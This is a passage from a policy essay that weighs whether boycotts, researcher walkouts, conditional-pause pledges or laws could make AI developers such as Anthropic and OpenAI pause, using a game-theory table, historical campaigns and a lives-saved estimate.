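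The real loss would be even smaller, because the company can sell the computing power that departing subscribers used or train its next model with it. OpenAI has also kept going after much worse news. EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, a gap about four hundred times as large, in percentage terms, as the loss from the cancellations. The QuitGPT boycott early in the year did not prevent later growth either. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50 percent that quarter. About two million paying subscribers would have to leave to cost OpenAI even 1 percent of its revenue.

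Losing key researchers could cost far more, though nobody has published a good estimate and the one here is rough. Anthropic's annual rate of sales grew by $10 billion in October, according to TMTPost. If a group of leading researchers quit and set this growth back by one month, the company's annual rate of sales would be $10 billion lower than otherwise throughout the following year. It would therefore lose about $10 billion in sales, more than four hundred times the cost of the boycott. October may have been unusual, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the filing that growth could slow sharply. If growth were a tenth as fast, the researchers' departure would still cost about $1 billion.

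The one-month setback is a guess. Anthropic's shares rose in November after it chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks, which is a reason not to take these sums too literally.

Under the cost model that explains why Birmingham's merchants gave in, a company yields only when continued protest would cost it more than the concession. A real pause would be extremely expensive. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is more than $100 billion a year, more than its current sales, so the company has to keep growing to pay its bills. It could still sell access to its existing models during a pause, but customers would have less reason to pay for them each year if a rival kept improving its own.

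No realistic consumer boycott would come near that cost. A walkout by most of a company's researchers might, because it would stop the work whether or not management agreed. OpenAI's employees came close to showing this in 2023, when their threat to leave brought Altman back. But they were defending the company's growth and their own shares in it, and striking for a pause would mean giving up both.

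### Why one company's pause might change little

If a campaign forced Anthropic to stop training new models, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would continue. Customers and researchers who wanted the best models would move to them, and the world might be about as dangerous as before, with a different company in the lead. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of AI developers, says their employers face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

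A pause by the leading company alone would still do some good. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field," since other companies hurry to catch up. If so, they would hurry less after the leader stopped. Mowshowitz uses the same concession against Amodei, arguing that when Anthropic stays at the front to spread good safety practices, it also encourages everyone else to race toward superintelligence.

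An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two companies each value survival at 100 points. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both continue, 18 percent if only one does, and 5 percent if both pause. A company earns 30 points of profit if both continue, 50 if it continues alone, 25 if both pause, and nothing if it pauses alone. To a company, each outcome is worth the sum of 100 and its profit, multiplied by the chance of survival. If both continue, that is 0.80 × (100 + 30), or 104 points.

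| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 119 | 82 |
| The company continues | 123 | 104 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. So both continue and get 104 each, although they would get 119 each if both paused. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or indifferent to extinction.

A company that promises a conditional pause, as Stop the AI Race asks, doesn't risk pausing alone, because it carries on as before unless its rival credibly stops too. At worst it still gets the 104 it was already getting, and it may get 119. So Trazzi could reasonably hope that Hassabis would agree to such a promise within weeks.

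The promise has two weaknesses. A company that signed and then secretly continued would get 123 points, so each company would need proof that the other had stopped. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying promises of this kind, and the protesters and the companies agree on that point. The promise also appeals only to a company that expects a joint pause to help. If pausing together lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 18 percent, it would be worth 102.5 points, less than continuing. Amodei's position seems similar. He wants time for safety research, but he thinks that research needs increasingly capable models to study, and he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from.

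Even if every American company signed, the condition might never be met, because "every other major developer" presumably includes Chinese companies. The promise might therefore slow nobody, but it would at least show which companies were refusing to sign. Campaigners could then target those companies rather than choosing the nearest office.

PauseAI's answer is the other one, to put pressure on governments. A law would bind every company in a country at once, as the Civil Rights Act bound southern restaurants. Citizens can also use their votes to seek a law, which largely avoids the objection that a minority is coercing everyone else. ABC News lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and pushback from President Trump.

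An American law would not bind China. Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement to reach would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and one to limit the speed of self-improvement harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. He doesn't propose a treaty to halt development, which would be harder than any of these.

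### The campaigns that activists cite

Defenders of civil disobedience often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Chenoweth and Stephan found that about half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, twice the rate of armed ones. Chenoweth later added a rule of thumb that no government in their data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, but has since noted exceptions.

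The campaigns in the study were all against governments or occupiers, which depend on soldiers and officials who may waver when their own neighbors are in the crowd. To train a model, Anthropic needs only its employees and suppliers to cooperate. The study therefore gives some reason to prefer nonviolence to violence, but almost no evidence about the odds of beating a company. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people, while the "Freeze AI Now" protests in October may have drawn little more than a thousand.

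The European campaign against genetically modified crops is a closer parallel, because it targeted a profitable new technology whose harms were uncertain. It also succeeded quickly. Seed companies were expanding fast in 1996, but over the next three years opposition in Britain rose from about a third of the public to about half. The supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. Several European governments then blocked new approvals, and the European Union granted none from late 1998 until 2004.

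The campaigners against genetically modified food had advantages that AI protesters lack. Modified ingredients gave shoppers no benefit they could see, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI and like it. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soya instead, so giving in cost them little. Green parties had joined several governments, which gave the campaigners political allies, and an unrelated scandal over mad cow disease had recently destroyed trust in official assurances about food. Some campaigners also destroyed property by tearing up fields of test crops, so the campaign doesn't fully fit Niebuhr's sense of nonviolent coercion.

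It also did not stop the technology elsewhere. American farmers kept planting modified crops, which covered more than 70 million hectares by 2018. This hardly mattered to a European who wanted to keep such food off the shelves at home, but it would matter a great deal to someone who fears extinction, because a dangerous AI system would be just as dangerous if it were built in another country.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI protests change what developers do. Such a study would be hard to carry out because AI protesters have held only a few dozen events, aimed at a handful of companies, whereas Wasow could compare hundreds of protests across thousands of counties. By September 2026, a resignation, a frightening incident and a public statement by more than a thousand employees had also come within about three months of each other, and nobody could separate the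 effect of a march from theirs. Claims that the protests are working or have backfired are guesses for now.

### Who the disinherited are

Niebuhr justified coercion by the equality it would bring. Black southerners could point out that they were not allowed to vote. The harm that AI protesters fear is in the future and would affect everyone, and experts disagree about how likely it is. The protesters include former AI researchers, students and a retired teacher. They can vote, and they are no poorer or less free than most of their neighbors.

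One reply is that the people who would lose most cannot yet protest. Extinction would deprive children of most of their lives and later generations of any life. This is a serious moral claim, but it fits Niebuhr's argument poorly, because he recommended noncooperation to people whose oppressors needed their labor and purchases. Future generations have nothing to withhold, and anyone who acts for them has to guess what they would want.

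A better reply is that the inequality lies in who decides. A few executives are taking a risk with everyone's lives, and most of the people exposed to it have had no say. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at such length about the risks to investors and said little about the dangers to everybody else. Investors who dislike the odds can decline to buy the shares, but the public has no way to opt out. Niebuhr cared about unequal power at least as much as unequal wealth, so he might well have thought this complaint just. The complaint supports a demand for public control of AI more directly than a demand for a pause, since a public that had control might choose to go ahead.

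The protesters' comfortable position doesn't count against them. Thomas Clarkson campaigned against slavery without ever having been a slave. But the usual evidence that a grievance is real is the visible suffering of the people who complain, and these protesters lack it. Their case therefore depends on whether the danger is as great as they think, and Niebuhr's warning about self-deception applies to frightened people as well as to rich ones.

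Developers can also point to people whom a pause would harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, people who are sick now will die because of a delay. Many of them live in poor countries and could be called disinherited as fairly as anyone. He adds that if democratic countries hold back, authoritarian states may build the technology first.

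A rough calculation shows that the case for a pause depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously to the developers, that more capable AI would prevent half of these deaths, and that a one-year pause would delay this by exactly one year. The pause would then result in 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, the pause needs to remove only about a twenty-seventh of it, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should reject even a pause that would remove it completely.

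The calculation leaves out future generations, who would count in favor of a pause, and the chance that a dictatorship would use the time to get ahead, which would count against one. It also assumes that medical progress would stop for the year. But under a conditional pause, scientists could keep using existing models, which are already good enough to help with research.

Amodei no longer disputes that some delay is worthwhile. He wrote in September that an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He and the people outside his office disagree about whether developers can use that time well while they continue to build.
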